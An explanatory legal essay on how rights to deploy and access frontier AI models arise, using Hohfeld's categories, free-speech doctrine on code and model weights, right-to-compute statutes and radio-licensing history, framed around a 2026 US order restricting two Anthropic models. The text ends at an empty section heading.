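# Legal rights to deploy and access frontier AI models: how they are created, allocated and revoked

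## What is a right to deploy or access an AI model?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can spend hundreds of millions of dollars building one. Until recently, the company that trained a model decided when to release it and who could use it. Governments have begun to share in these decisions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a government license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department had lifted the controls by July 1 (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

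Whether anyone lost a right in those weeks depends on what "right" means. A company may be free to sell a model even though no one is obliged to let it, and a customer may lawfully use a model for years without having any claim to continued access. Lawyers have had terms for these distinctions since 1913, but applying them requires knowing how a model gets from the company to the person using it.

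### How a model reaches its users

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so control over access depends mostly on who has a copy.

Developers most commonly keep a model's weights on servers they control and let people send requests to the model. Members of the public do this through an app or a website. Businesses use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers, often on behalf of their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places these options on a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models available through a single app, models available through an API, and models that customers can adapt through the API without holding the weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download,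 are further along the scale and include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit their use, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes setting access according to a model's capability, lists these controls and notes that the developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. Websites that host model files can take them down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can still run it or post it elsewhere.

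Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone the means to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which makes a model available, from access, which also takes money, equipment and skill. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running even a compressed version on one's own machines took at least eight specialist chips at about $25,000 each, or some $200,000 before the cost of servers. A university department could be permitted to use the model but unable to do so unless it paid someone else to host it.

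Developers also use their own models internally to write code, generate training data and run research, sometimes long before outsiders see them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) applies the term "internal deployment" to cases where a company makes a model available only within the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to limiting the term to unreleased models, since giving a model sensitive research to do raises much the same concerns whether or not the public can also use that model. Legal definitions of deployment vary too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found several legal frameworks in which a company "deploys" a system merely by using it. In the more usual sense, deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer, and a rule about deployment in that sense does not cover the developer's own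 use of an unreleased model.

### Four things that "a right" can mean

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld argued that judges and scholars used the word "right" for four different legal relations and drew false conclusions when they confused one with another. He distinguished the four by pairing each with the position of the other party and with the position its holder would be in without it. He called the first a privilege, though "liberty", which he thought the closest synonym, sounds more natural today.

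| Position | What it means | The other party has | Its opposite | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | The holder has no duty to refrain from the act | No claim that the holder refrain | Duty | No law forbids a developer to release its model |
| Claim | Somebody owes it to the holder to act, or to keep out of the way | A duty | No claim | A contract obliges the developer to supply a customer for a year |
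| Power | The holder can change somebody's legal position | A liability | Disability | An agency can, by an order, make a lawful release unlawful |
| Immunity | The other party cannot change the holder's position | A disability | Liability | A statute denies the agency any means of ending a license early |

"Liability" here has nothing to do with paying damages. It means being exposed to a change that somebody else can make.

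A liberty to do something does not include a claim that others let you do it. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they do not promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and an owner who holds on to the dish so tightly that he gets none does not wrong him. Much access to AI models works this way. A researcher who opens an account does nothing unlawful by using the model, but she has no legal complaint when the developer closes the account unless a contract or statute gives her a claim to continued access.

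Good judges have overlooked the difference between a person's liberty to do something and a duty on others not to interfere. In Quinn v. Leathem, Lord Lindley reasoned from a man's liberty to earn his living as he chose to a general duty on everybody not to prevent him. Hohfeld replied that the duty does not follow from the liberty. The law may add such a duty, but whether it should is a question of justice and policy that has to be argued. Reasoning that a company is free to release its model, and that the government therefore may not stop it, makes the same mistake. The company's freedom to release is a liberty and does not include an immunity from government interference, which needs a separate source.

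A claim to be supplied also needs a source, and Hohfeld's account of the innkeeper suggests one form it could take. In Hohfeld's day, a traveler had the power, by asking for a room and offering the price, to put an innkeeper under a duty to take him in. The innkeeper could end that power only by going out of business. A legislature that wanted the public to have secure access to frontier models could give would-be users the same power over developers. That would go much further than leaving people free to use whatever a developer chooses to offer.

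Most familiar rights combine several of these positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a computer's owner, who has a liberty to use the machine, a claim that others leave it alone, powers to lend or sell it, and an immunity that keeps others from giving it away. A right to deploy a model could include all of these positions or only the liberty. Writers on AI do not always mean the same kind of thing by a right to AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on public space, defines its "Right to AI" as communities' authority to reshape the systems that affect them and, if necessary, shut them down. This is a power over other people's deployments rather than a right to use AI systems.

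### Allowed unless forbidden, forbidden until licensed

Legal systems apply one of two default rules to a new activity. Under the first, people may do whatever no law prohibits. Hohfeld quotes an English judge, Baron Alderson, who said that a trader in a free country has, at first sight, the privilege of running his business as he sees fit "in all matters not contrary to law". Under the second, a law bans the activity for everyone, and an authority then permits particular people to do it. Driving and surgery are regulated this way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses extending the second rule to AI by requiring a licence to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them.

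The two rules might permit the same models on a given day, but they differ while the government is still deciding whether to allow a model. If an agency needs four months to judge a model, the public can use it during those months only under the first rule. The first rule also requires the agency to find a ground for intervening, whereas the second requires the developer to satisfy the agency before earning anything from the model. Either rule can apply to just part of an industry. The Commerce Department's letter moved two named models from the first rule to the second, and only for foreign nationals.

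The word "license" can refer to a private contract or a government permit. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which calls for developers to write ethical limits into their licenses, explains in a footnote that it means a contract and not a permit. In a contract of this kind, the software's owner agrees not to object to certain uses, whereas a government grants a public license to lift a prohibition. Someone who needs both is not free to act with only one. Enforcement also differs, because an owner has to discover a breach and sue for breach of contract or infringement of its intellectual property, while the Commerce Department's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

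In practice, most access comes from private permission. Developers grant and withdraw access to their hosted models under their terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. They can also choose their customers. Before the cut-off, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to developers and subscribers generally but offered Mythos 5 only to chosen cybersecurity defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. No agency drew up that list, and a customer left off it had no legal claim unless some other law provided one. Long use does not by itself improve a customer's legal position either. One of the judgments that Hohfeld cites, about permission to enter land, holds that the permission never becomes an interest in the land, however long a person enjoys it. A government license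 may become an entitlement that US courts protect by requiring fair procedure, but that protection comes from public law, not from terms of service.

### Three senses of "pre-existing"

People who ask whether a right to deploy is "created by law" or "pre-existing" may have any of three questions in mind.

In one sense, a right to deploy or access an AI model is a moral right. Moral rights rest on moral reasons, while legal rights rest on the laws of a particular society, and a person can have a moral right without a legal one. A developer would have a moral right to release a model if stopping the release would wrong the developer, regardless of the law.

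Another question is whether the right has constitutional rank, so that an ordinary statute cannot take it away. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Americans have an immunity because Congress has no power to make them kneel daily before a cross. Such a right precedes every statute but not law itself, because a constitution is also law.

The third question is only about the default rule. Where nobody has legislated, people are free to act, and in that limited sense their liberty predates any statute on the subject. But it may have no constitutional protection. If a town has never regulated food stalls, anyone is free to open one, but the town can usually start requiring permits next year.

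Suppose a developer objects that a licensing bill would take away its right to release models. A senator replies that no such right ever existed, and an open-source programmer insists that people may share knowledge whatever Congress thinks. All three could be correct, because the developer is talking about the default rule, the senator about the Constitution and the programmer about morality. Checking the developer's claim requires a search of existing statutes, while the senator's requires constitutional case law and the programmer's requires moral argument.

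The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a right to be provided with something is indeterminate until institutions establish who must provide it and how much, whereas everybody can respect a right to be left alone by not interfering. By this argument, a moral claim not to be stopped from publishing an AI model is easier to state than a moral claim to be supplied with one, because it is hard to say who, before any law or contract, owes a researcher in another country access. This does not make access less important. Other philosophers reply that enforcing a right to be left alone also takes courts and police, and that a claim to medical care can be as urgent as a claim not to be assaulted. O'Neill's argument concerns whether a claim to access can exist before institutions do, and it doesn't count against creating one.

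### One model, four parties

Suppose a developer in California hosts a frontier model and has not published the weights. A firm in Ohio builds a product on the API. A security researcher in Brazil has an ordinary account. A federal agency buys access for its staff and also helps decide how the country regulates technology. Congress then passes a statute that requires a license to deploy such a model and separate approval for foreign users, and lets the agency suspend a license on grounds listed in the statute.

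| Party | With no special statute | Under the licensing statute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liberty to release or withhold; powers to grant access and, as its contracts allow, to end it | Duty not to deploy until licensed; then a liberty within the license, exposed to suspension; immunity from suspension on unlisted grounds |
| Ohio firm | Liberty to use the model within the terms; a claim to service only as far as the contract promises it | The same, but only while the developer's license lasts; no standing with the agency unless the statute grants it |
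| Brazilian researcher | Liberty to use the account; no claim to keep it beyond what the contract gives | May lose the account unless the developer obtains approval for foreign users |
| Agency | A customer like the others; no power made for AI models | Power to license and suspend on the listed grounds, and a disability beyond them |

The agency's entry in the middle column needs qualifying. As a buyer, an agency has no more claim to be served on its own terms than the Ohio firm has. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* recounts that when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to let them power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. But an agency may also hold general powers that nobody wrote with AI in mind. The Commerce Department's letter cited existing export-control laws, and National Law Review's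 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of such authority against a particular frontier model. If those laws did authorize the order, Anthropic's liberty to deploy had always been subject to that power. The holder of a liberty can also be under a liability of this kind, and may not notice it until somebody uses the power.

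The Ohio firm's position changes even though the statute never mentions it. Contractor and colleagues note that a private licensor can pass on only the permissions it has the power to give. Similarly, a developer that has lost its public license cannot make deployment lawful by contract. Whether the firm can recover its losses depends on what its contract provides for interruptions. The Brazilian researcher may be even worse off. If only the developer must obtain approval, the researcher has broken no rule, has received no order and may have nothing to appeal.

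If the developer had published the weights before the statute passed, Congress could still forbid people within its jurisdiction to run the model, and their liberty to run it would end when the law took effect. But the copy on the researcher's machine in Brazil would still work. Hohfeld warned against confusing a legal power with the physical ability to bring something about, and here Congress would have only the legal power.

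## Does a right to deploy exist before any statute grants it?

In Hohfeld's terms, a developer's liberty to release a model gives it no immunity from a new licensing law, so it needs another legal ground to defeat one. It might argue that releasing a model is speech, that a maker may use what it has made, or that a state legislature has already declared people free to compute. Customers are in a weaker position, because they want to use a model that belongs to someone else.

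### Is software speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, used it to challenge a licensing system for software. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it, and posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. Bernstein had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study for lawmakers who want to restrict dangerous AI, recounts his complaint that he was not free to teach the method, present it at conferences or post it for discussion.

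A federal district court agreed with him in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court did too in 1999, by two votes to one. By then the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of such software, under the same branch of law that it cited against Anthropic in June 2026. The panel objected that officials could refuse a license with almost no standards, no firm deadline and no review by a court. But its decision is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the Supreme Court never took up the question.

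Other appeals courts have agreed that source code expresses ideas, but have let the government regulate what a program does. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. So whether a developer has a right to release an AI model may depend on which part of the model it wants to release.

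| Material | What it is | Position under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Instructions in a programming language, which people write and read | Several appeals courts protect it, but they also weigh what the program does |
| Object code | The machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code | Unsettled |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Unsettled; Mark and Scher think courts would probably not protect them |
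| Outputs | The text, images or actions that a model produces for a user | Unsettled; Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect what a person uses a model to express |

Engineers write and debate training algorithms in languages such as Python, much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. But nobody discusses trillions of weights one at a time, and the weights direct a machine rather than inform a person. Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to object code. The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected, since Bernstein's case concerned only source code. Mark and Scher read the court as having refused that protection, so their comparison has less precedent behind it than they suggest.

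The fact that nobody can read a model's weights does not settle whether they are protected as speech. Nobody can read the numbers on a film disc either, yet a ban on selling the disc would plainly burden speech. A better reason for treating weights differently is that a director has decided what the disc will show, whereas a developer does not know what its model will write until somebody prompts it. The case for protecting weights then depends largely on the case for protecting outputs.

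Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Eugene Volokh, in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), argues for strong protection. He points out that the Supreme Court has protected the speech of foreign propagandists and of the dead because listeners benefit from it, and that listeners can benefit from a model's answers too. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that outputs are not protected because a model has no constitutional rights, its developer built it to produce almost any message rather than a particular one, and a user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. He concludes that listeners have no right to hear outputs, since there is no speech without a speaker.

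Mark and Scher take a position between them. In their view, a person who uses a model to draft a campaign leaflet is still speaking, even if the wording surprises her. They doubt that a model could itself be a speaker, and they think protection depends on how much autonomy the model has. By that reasoning, using a chatbot to draft the leaflet has a stronger claim to protection than running an agent that operates other people's software overnight.

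Even if the First Amendment fully protected a model's outputs, its developer would not automatically have a right to deploy it. A newspaper's articles are protected speech, but its printing works must still obey the fire code. However, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper in 1983 because it singled out the press, so a legislature can't escape the First Amendment just by regulating the tools of speech. A licensing law that applied only to language models would look more like the ink tax than the fire code, although the legislature might have a good reason for singling them out.

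These arguments already affect legislation. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms display a notice that their output might be inaccurate. The bill had passed almost unanimously. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she objected that it covered artistic work never meant to be factual and might violate free-speech protections, though no court had tested the free-speech argument. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds.

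### When the government requires a license to speak

US courts are most suspicious of laws that stop speech before it occurs, which lawyers call prior restraints. In 1971, the Nixon administration tried and failed to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have blocked publication only if it were sure to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, the government persuaded a district judge to bar The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

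Mark and Scher think a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet this very demanding test, because the scheme would forbid researchers to publish their findings. They expect courts to judge a licensing system for model releases more leniently, under rules first developed for film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and in Freedman v. Maryland (1965) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. The Court objected that Maryland left the exhibitor to bear the delay and the trouble of going to court, but it did not rule out screening films in advance. It held that a censor must, within a short fixed time, either grant the license or go to court to stop the film. The censor must then prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. Later cases added that licensing officials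 need clear standards.

Under these rules, an AI licensing agency could not keep a model under review indefinitely or refuse it merely because release seemed contrary to the public interest. The rule on burden of proof is harder to apply to AI, because approval regulation ordinarily makes the applicant show that its product is safe, whereas Freedman makes the government justify a refusal. The two might be compatible if the developer had to supply the evidence and the agency had to defend a refusal in court. In FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought that the city did not have to bring the case or carry the burden, partly because applicants whose livelihood depends on a license have a strong reason to sue, which is also true of frontier developers.

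Some licensing systems do not need the Freedman safeguards. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in a park, because officials granted the permits without regard to what anyone would say there. It still required adequate standards to guide officials' decisions. Whether an AI license is content-neutral depends on what the license requires. A rule that developers must protect their weights against theft is unrelated to content, while a test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's output.

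If a court treats the second kind of test as content-based, it will apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Mark and Scher think a bioweapons test could pass. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either was about to attack. They are less sure that courts would accept the risk of losing control of an AI system as a justification, because judges may find it too abstract. They also note that safety training can shift a model's political slant, so a developer could argue that a mandatory test of dangerous conduct censors opinion as a side effect.

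A content-neutral rule need only substantially serve an important government interest, and the government has usually won these cases. Mark and Scher collect cases in which courts upheld a registration duty for sellers of trading software, a prosecution for exporting nuclear simulation software, and restrictions on files for making guns. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in TikTok v. Garland (2025). The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market, but unanimously upheld the law because Congress was worried about China's access to users' data rather than about what users said.

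Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and court review would probably survive a legal challenge. Both work for organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and want such laws to succeed, so their concession that algorithms are probably protected is more persuasive than their optimism about licensing. They advise legislators to assume that courts will protect models strongly.

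### Does making a model give its maker a right to use it?

A developer pays the engineers who design a model and buys the chips and electricity to train it, so it may seem entitled to do as it likes with the result. John Locke made the best-known argument of this kind in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that each person owns himself and therefore his labor. When he works on something that nobody owns, he joins his labor to it, and others wrong him if they take it, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for them. On this account, property exists before government, and people set up governments largely to protect it.

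Locke held that a master owns what his servant's labor produces, so a company could likewise own its engineers' work. Training data poses a harder problem because other people made the text and images, and someone who works on another person's goods does not ordinarily come to own them. A defender of the company's claim can answer that an author still has her book after a developer copies it for training, but the author may reply that she has lost readers.

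Even if the developer's title is good, ownership does not include a right to use a thing in every way. The owner of a car, for example, needs a license to drive it on a public road. Deployment also goes well beyond a maker's use of its own product, because it puts the model in the hands of perhaps millions of other people. Locke himself thought that laws regulate property once people live under a government. His argument supports a complaint about confiscation better than it supports a right of mass release.

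Robert Hale, an economist and legal realist who taught law at Columbia, argued that property depends on state coercion from the start. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he observed that no law forbids a hungry man to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any food that somebody else owns. The owner can set terms because officials will enforce that prohibition. A developer can likewise charge for a hosted model partly because trade-secret, copyright and computer-crime laws deter others from copying it. The developer already relies on the state to exclude other people, so it can hardly call a licensing law the state's first intrusion.

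Hale's reply has limits. Police also enforce the right not to be assaulted, and few people conclude that a legislature invented it. The reply also has little force against a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to use, because that developer is relying on its liberty to act rather than on its property, and is not asking officials to exclude anybody.

US courts once protected that liberty vigorously in business matters. In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. The justices found a freedom of contract in the Constitution's rule that no state may take away liberty without due process of law. The Court abandoned this approach during the Depression. In West Coast Hotel v. Parrish (1937), it upheld a minimum wage for women and described the public support of underpaid workers as a subsidy to their employers,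 which is close to Hale's view of markets.

Judges have had two main reasons for holding back since then. The Constitution does not mention freedom of contract, so a judge who enforces it may be imposing one contested economic theory. Elected legislatures are also better placed to weigh competing interests and correct their own mistakes. Courts now generally ask only whether a legislature could rationally have thought that an economic rule would serve a legitimate purpose. That test is easy to meet. In Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, even though it accepted that the requirement might often be wasteful.

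A few laws fail even this test. Two federal appeals courts have struck down rules that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell coffins, after finding that they served no purpose except protecting funeral directors from competition. Another court upheld a similar rule. A frontier license designed only to protect the largest developers might therefore fail the test, but one meant to prevent bioweapons or cyberattacks would almost certainly pass.

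### Laws that declare a right to compute

A legislature can give economic activity more protection than the Constitution does. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The definition is broad enough to include machine learning, software and online services. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is nearly the test courts apply to content-based limits on speech. The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way of achieving it.

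The Act counts permit requirements as restrictions, so a Montana license requirement for deploying a model would have to pass the test. The Act's list of qualifying interests includes preventing fraud and harm from deepfakes. It doesn't include catastrophic misuse, but it is open-ended, and the legislators mentioned in the preamble technology industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may endanger public health and safety. The phrase "for lawful purposes" is a possible loophole. If Montana made it a crime to release an untested model, the state could argue that such a release no longer had a lawful purpose. If a court accepted this argument, the Act would restrain the state very little.

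Supporters argue that the right predates the statute. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* calls computing an extension of rights people already hold, not a privilege the government grants. In *Right to compute explained*, Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, similarly object to requiring a government "permission slip" to develop and use AI. The Montana Act itself traces the right to the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression.

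If the state constitution already required this test for every limit on computing, the Act would add very little, but its supporters clearly think it adds something. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, Morabito told legislators that a similar bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". By moving that burden, the Act created a new legal protection, whatever moral right lies behind it. A later Montana legislature could repeal that protection by an ordinary vote, unless the state's courts found the same right in the constitution.

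Morabito works for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislatures. In its 2026 policy toolkit, ALEC promotes the Right to Compute Act and warns that broad licensing could slow software development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). In May, Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) listed right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, but named only Montana's as enacted. New Hampshire's HB 1124 later ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on June 10, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not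 passed it by mid-August.

Some New Hampshire legislators have also proposed CACR 6, which would put the right in the state constitution. This would protect it much more strongly, because an ordinary state statute could not override it. But states have been far more willing to regulate AI than to limit their own power to do so. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws between January and July 1.

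Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks state laws that override local ones, told Route Fifty that no right is absolute and that nobody has guaranteed access to everything on a computer. This is a stronger objection to the slogan than to the Montana Act, which allows restrictions that pass its test. But she also mentioned protecting elderly people from scams, and the practical dispute is over how much proof a town should need before acting to protect them.

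The Act restrains only Montana's state and local governments, and it disclaims any effect on federal law. Montana could not have bound Congress, because the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law. If Congress required a license to deploy a frontier model, a developer in Montana would need one. Montana also could not exempt the developer from New York's rules when it serves customers there.

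### Is there a right to use another party's model?

Customers might start with the First Amendment, which protects receiving speech as well as speaking. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), it struck down a law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks. Those cases suggest that a customer may have her own objection when the government stops a willing developer from serving her. She could still lose, as TikTok users did when they joined the challenge to the 2024 law, which the Court upheld even though the app had some 170 million users in the United States.

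The same cases give her no claim against the developer, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. In 1976, when the Court extended listeners' rights to advertisements for drug prices, it added that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker. A developer that closes an account is no longer willing. A strong speech right for developers would also weaken their customers' claims to access. If a model's answers are the developer's own speech, a law that forces the developer to supply them may violate the developer's rights.

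The Brazilian researcher whose account depended on a US license has even less to rely on. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and a foreign individual abroad would face much the same obstacle. Her American colleagues could perhaps sue because they lost what she would have sent them, but that would not give her a claim of her own.

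Another possible basis for a right is equality, since some people can use the best models and others cannot. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection, like the First Amendment, applies to governments. It would forbid a licensing agency to admit users by race. The Supreme Court has applied very little scrutiny when Congress treats noncitizens differently, but it examines most such rules closely when states make them. Private developers owe equal treatment mainly under statutes, such as the federal civil rights law that forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. These statutes forbid refusing people on particular grounds, so a developer that serves nobody does not break them.

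A more ambitious version is that frontier models are becoming so important to work and education that everyone should have access to one. US constitutional law gives this little support. In San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez (1973), the Supreme Court declined to treat even schooling as a fundamental right under the federal Constitution. The moral argument may still be good, but Onora O'Neill's point about rights to be provided with things suggests that somebody has to decide who must supply the model, to whom and at what price, so it is an argument for passing a law that creates a right of access.

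### Which claims would limit a licensing law?

Of these claims, only the speech argument could stop Congress from regulating part of this area. Courts would probably strike down a federal license requirement for publishing AI research unless it addressed an immediate and grave danger, and a license requirement for publishing training algorithms would be legally risky. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule that refused models because of the political opinions they express. If courts treated a safety test as content-based, each ground on which an agency could refuse a model would also have to be narrow.

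For hosted models and published weights, the speech argument would more likely affect the licensing procedure than prevent licensing. Congress could require a license, but it might have to give the agency clear standards and a deadline, and let developers challenge a refusal quickly in court. Customers might be able to challenge a government-ordered cut-off, but they could not use the Constitution to make a developer serve them.

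Claims based on property or economic liberty would not stop a licensing law with a plausible safety purpose, though ownership may affect whether the government owes compensation. Right-to-compute laws could block a state or local licensing requirement, but not a federal one.

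## What does it mean for a statute to create the right?

If Congress passed a licensing law and the courts upheld it, developers would no longer be free to release a model just because no law forbade it. Their rights would depend on the license and the statute behind it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of powers the US government already has, concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress would therefore have to choose what kind of right to create.

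Supporters of licensing can argue that a developer would have no grievance if it later lost the right to deploy its model. Most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm have not agreed to the risk, so a public authority has to decide for them, and its evidence will change as people use the model. The authority can therefore withdraw permission when the evidence no longer supports it. The developer knew this when it accepted the license, so it was never promised a permanent right.

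This argument depends on how dangerous the model is, so it gives little reason to license one that is no riskier than those already on sale. Its last step is also disputed. A legislature that creates a right can plainly limit it, but US judges have disagreed about whether it can also decide how little procedure the holder gets before losing that right. Congress has been creating rights of this kind for about a century, and holders have often come to treat them as their own.

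### Radio licenses

In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Commerce Department could not hold radio stations to particular frequencies, and new stations began to broadcast over established ones. That November an Illinois judge protected the Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, against a newer station, Oak Leaves, because WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it. If other judges had followed him, the first broadcasters might have ended up owning their frequencies. Within weeks Congress required applicants for new licenses to waive such claims. The following February it passed the *Radio Act of 1927*, which provided for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods.

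Those words are still in force in section 301, the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020). Congress added there that no license creates any right beyond its terms, conditions and period. Under section 304, the U.S. Code's *Waiver by license of claims to particular frequency or of electromagnetic spectrum*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may license only applicants who have waived any claim that their earlier use of the spectrum might give them against the government's regulatory power.

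A frontier AI statute could copy both provisions. Developers already selling models would then have to give up any argument that years of lawful sales had earned them a right to continue. Congress probably could not also make them waive their free-speech claims, because courts limit the government's power to require people to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit.

In practice, many broadcasters have kept their frequencies for decades. Licenses originally lasted three years. *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing*, a law journal note from that period, explains that the short term reflected a belief in free competition, under which a station would keep its license only while it served the public interest. But when the FCC gave a Boston television channel to a rival applicant in 1969, the industry protested that nobody would invest in a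 station on those terms.

Congress eventually sided with the incumbents. Licenses now last up to eight years, and since 1996 the FCC has had to renew a broadcaster's license if the station has served the public interest and its owner has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The U.S. Code's *Application for license* bars the FCC from considering whether a rival would do better and requires it to offer a hearing before it refuses renewal. Under the U.S. Code's *Licenses*, the old license continues until the FCC makes a final decision. A broadcaster still has no right to its frequency beyond the license term, but it has a claim to another term if it meets the conditions.

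Licensees have also borrowed against licenses they do not own. Tracy Broadcasting, which ran an FM station in Wyoming, borrowed nearly $1.6 million from Valley Bank and went bankrupt in 2009. It listed about $1.2 million in assets, including an estimated $950,000 for its license. Because the FCC must approve every new licensee, it does not let a lender seize a license. Another creditor therefore argued that the bank had no security in the license or in the money from selling it. Two lower courts agreed, because Tracy had neither a buyer nor the FCC's approval for a sale when it went bankrupt.

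The Tenth Circuit appeals court reversed them. In *In re Tracy Broadcasting Corporation*, Judge Hartz (2012) reasoned that as soon as a licensee gets its license, it has a right to receive money from any future buyer and can pledge that right to a bank. This lets the licensee keep the economic value without taking control of the spectrum from the government. Hartz deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since overruled, but he added that he would probably have read the statute the same way.

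A much larger sale shows how valuable a license can be even when the government threatens to revoke it. EchoStar, the owner of Dish and Boost Mobile, was slow to build a phone network on its spectrum, and *EchoStar sell-off shows inefficiencies of exclusive spectrum* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) describes signs that the FCC was considering taking some of it back. EchoStar told a federal court that it had been instructed to sell or face revocation, according to *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It agreed to sell licenses to AT&T and SpaceX for $42.6 billion, and the FCC approved the sales in May 2026. EchoStar got a market price for spectrum that it did not own and could have lost without compensation.

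The companies that rented tower space to Dish fared worse. Dish told them that it no longer owed them anything under their contracts because the FCC had forced the sale. At least eight sued. The FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for such claims. Several EchoStar subsidiaries, including Dish Wireless, filed for bankruptcy on June 30 (FCC, 2026). The tower companies had depended on a license that somebody else held, much as a firm does when it builds a product on a developer's API.

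### Pollution allowances

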